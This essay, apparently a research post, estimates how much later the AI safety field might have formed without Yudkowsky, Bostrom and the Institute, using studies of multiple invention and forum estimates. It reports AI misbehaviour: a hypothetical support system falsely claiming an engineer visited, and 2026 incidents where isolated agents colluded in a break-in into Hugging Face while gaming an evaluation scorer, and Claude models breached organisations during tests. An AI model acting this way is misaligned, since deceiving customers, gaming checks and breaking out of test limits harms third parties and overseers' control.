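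Major inventions seem to have had much better odds of being developed by more than one person. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) examined about 190 of them made between 1800 and 1970. He found more than one serious attempt or workable description for 105, and in 72 cases at least two people had succeeded or come close. His list contains only inventions that became famous, so it leaves out anything that was never invented.

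Clancy considers an idea most fragile when its importance becomes obvious only in retrospect, because few people work on it at the time. Controlling superintelligence was such an idea in 2000, but less so by 2015, after Bostrom's book and several years of progress in deep learning. Losing the people who worked on it would therefore have done more damage in 2003 than in 2016. Potter is less worried about fragile ideas, because his list includes some inventions whose importance people recognised only later. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he did not separate those inventions from the ones whose importance people recognised at the time.

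Potter also had trouble deciding which inventors were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both found ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. Potter tried to exclude such copies. AI safety has many similar cases, since most of the people who might have founded the field had read Bostrom or Yudkowsky, or knew somebody who had.

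He counts an idea that nobody built only if it described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. He therefore counts a 1926 patent for a transistor, although its inventor probably never made one, but he would not count a remark that such a device would be nice to have. By this rule, Joy's warning would not count as an early invention of AI safety, but Weld and Etzioni's planning rules might.

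All this research is about discoveries and inventions, not fields. It is clear whether an invention like the telephone works, and whoever patents it first may get rich, so several people have a reason to race. Nobody in 2000 was competing to run a charity for the control of superintelligence. A field also needs salaries, recruits and people who will stay when the work goes badly. The rates for inventions are therefore probably too high for institutions, particularly in the years before companies had a commercial reason to care about AI safety.

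### What people have guessed

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, the 2025 post about a world without Yudkowsky's influence, is the most detailed published attempt to answer this question. In its scenario, DeepMind and OpenAI do not exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies quietly develop language models as office tools, and in 2025 these models are still only about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

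Accidents happen, but nobody draws a general lesson from them. A telephone company rewards its customer-service system for closing complaints quickly, so the system learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologises, and its suppliers sell more monitoring software. By 2026 the suppliers are advertising "variance control" instead of safety. Companies then spend heavily on larger models. By 2028 AI has almost caught up with one of the faster real-world forecasts, and safety finally looks urgent, but it is probably too late.

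The post says that none of this is evidence. The story also assumes much of what it concludes, since it begins with Russell and Hinton never worrying about AI. But it describes how companies could fix a long series of faults without anybody founding a field.

One reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much more like the real one. The reader guessed that by 2025 AI progress would be six months to a year behind, with less attention to possible doom and less alignment work. Philosophy courses and films already discussed thinking machines, Kurzweil and Moravec had already published their forecasts, and founders would have met investors some other way. The author answered that people too easily assume technology would have developed on schedule, noting that solar power got little investment for a couple of decades.

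The reader estimated that AI would be delayed by six to twelve months. Safety research could be delayed by fifteen years even if AI were delayed by only one. The reader expected less alignment work but did not say when it would have begun.

LessWrong readers had argued about similar numbers in 2023. One thought their community had brought advanced AI forward by around five years. Another gave a 3 percent chance that the speed-up was more than a decade, and a third expected that AGI would arrive less than four years later without the community. Only one participant estimated the effect on safety, guessing that direct effort would have been about a hundredth as large without LessWrong.

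Someone defending the forum made that guess, and it is about the amount of work, not its date. Converting it into a delay requires assuming a growth rate. If safety research grows tenfold every five years, a field with a hundredth of the effort is ten years behind, or six years behind if the tenfold growth takes three years.

In an older discussion about MIRI alone, one of its research fellows thought MIRI had reduced the danger from AI, but by less than ten percentage points. Another participant thought MIRI would have been valuable even if it had only led someone like Peter Norvig or Bill Gates to take up the problem a couple of years sooner. Neither figure comes from data, but even people who wanted MIRI to exist claimed a modest effect for it.

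### Years of preparation

A field that forms late does less harm if dangerous AI is late as well. What matters for safety is how long researchers have to prepare:

years of preparation = date of dangerous AI – date the field forms.

Removing the Institute may change both dates. In the table below, all the numbers are invented.

| Delay in the field | Delay in AI | Effect on preparation |
|---|---|---|
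| 10 years | 1 year | 9 years less |
| 10 years | 5 years | 5 years less |
| 4 years | 5 years | 1 year more |

The last row is possible because the same people may have sped up both AI and AI safety. Yudkowsky, for example, seems to have helped both DeepMind and OpenAI get started. Someone who believes his influence brought AI forward by five years and the safety field by only four has to conclude that it left the world with one year less to prepare.

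Small pushes probably had small effects. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's 2023 essay, one participant accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200–500 billion. The participant guessed that this increase of 2 to 5 percent would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Helping to found a leading laboratory could matter far more than launching one product. It might also lead rivals to invest by showing them what is possible. For that reason, another LessWrong commenter distrusted the argument that someone else would have done the same work anyway.

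Some years are also more useful to safety researchers than others. If companies had ignored large language models until later, computer chips would have kept getting cheaper. Once somebody noticed that larger models work better, developers could have scaled them up very quickly. Both the 2025 post and one of the LessWrong commenters predict this rapid scaling. Safety researchers would then have had less time with systems capable enough to learn from but too weak to do much damage.

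A useful measure of the delay is therefore what AI could do at each date. DeepMind's safety team existed at least five years before ChatGPT. If other companies had hired such teams only after complaints about their chatbots, the teams would have started work when millions of people were already using the systems. That would be a serious delay even if AI had developed several years earlier and the gap in calendar years looked small.

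### Do the 2026 incidents set a latest date?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

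People can be alarmed by an incident of this size without having read Bostrom. If no safety field had existed by then, the incident would surely have led somebody to fund research. Something similar happened in November 1988, when a program written by a graduate student spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Within weeks, DARPA set up an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

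However, the date would depend on how quickly AI had developed. Comparable incidents might have come in 2027 if AI had been a year behind, or in 2031 if it had been five years behind. Researchers would then have needed a few more years to produce useful results. On these assumptions, a well-funded field could have formed more than a decade later than it did, when very capable agents were already in use.

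Alarm might also have produced a narrower kind of work. The centre at Carnegie Mellon existed to respond to emergencies, and an AI company could respond to a break-in by building stronger barriers between its test systems and the internet. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Engineers had known since the simulated bicycle of 1998 that machines can exploit their scoring, so they might have treated the agents' behaviour as the same fault on a larger scale.

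The safety field also affected how people understood the incident. METR grew out of an organisation that Christiano had founded, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published its own report. Without these organisations, OpenAI might have investigated itself or hired a computer security firm, which would have known a lot about break-ins but less about why trained agents cooperate in one.

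The field may even have affected whether these incidents happened. The agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, and AI companies run such tests partly because safety researchers urged them to measure dangerous abilities before releasing a model. With fewer tests, the first serious break-in might have come from a customer's agent instead, possibly later and with no one monitoring it. So the incidents are good evidence that AI was capable of such break-ins by 2026, but they set only a rough limit on how much later the field could have formed.

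### A different field

A field that formed later would probably also have studied different problems. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree with a sturdy trunk and fragile branches and twigs. He expects others to rediscover the most important ideas, but not the details.

He takes some of his evidence from periods when politics kept scientists apart. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the topics of papers on the two sides drifted further apart each year. The Cold War kept scientists apart for longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems. American mathematicians had also done much less than their numbers would suggest in subjects that had depended on Andrei Kolmogorov and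 his student Vladimir Arnold, who developed them in Moscow.

The Institute's mathematics seems less likely than other parts of the field to have developed without it. Several groups had arrived at reward hacking, adversarial examples and learning from human judgements on their own, but hardly anybody else was using Löb's theorem to ask how a machine could trust its successor. One LessWrong commenter expected that a field founded by Bostrom, by Russell or by machine learning engineers would have done less work on the foundations of agency and talked less about machines that maximise a score. If engineers had founded it, verification, adversarial examples and fairness might have stayed at the centre for some time, and it was unclear when alignment would have become the main problem.

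A few researchers have described how the Institute affected their own choices. In the discussion of *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one recalled starting safety work before reading *Superintelligence*, and despite knowing about the Institute, whose approach did not appeal to them. This person might have worked on safety without the Institute, but already knew of it when they started. Another researcher wrote on LessWrong that without Yudkowsky, the mathematics of agents would still have been attractive, but possibly for its uses in biology or in making AI more capable. In that case, some of the same theorems might have existed without anyone applying them to safety.

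A different founder could also have started early and chosen the wrong methods. Another LessWrong commenter imagined a small organisation that set out around 2010 to make the best AI designs of the time safe. Its concrete results might have attracted researchers and donors who could switch to deep learning once it began to outperform other methods. Or the organisation might have committed itself to methods that looked ridiculous by 2015, and discredited AI safety for everyone who came after.
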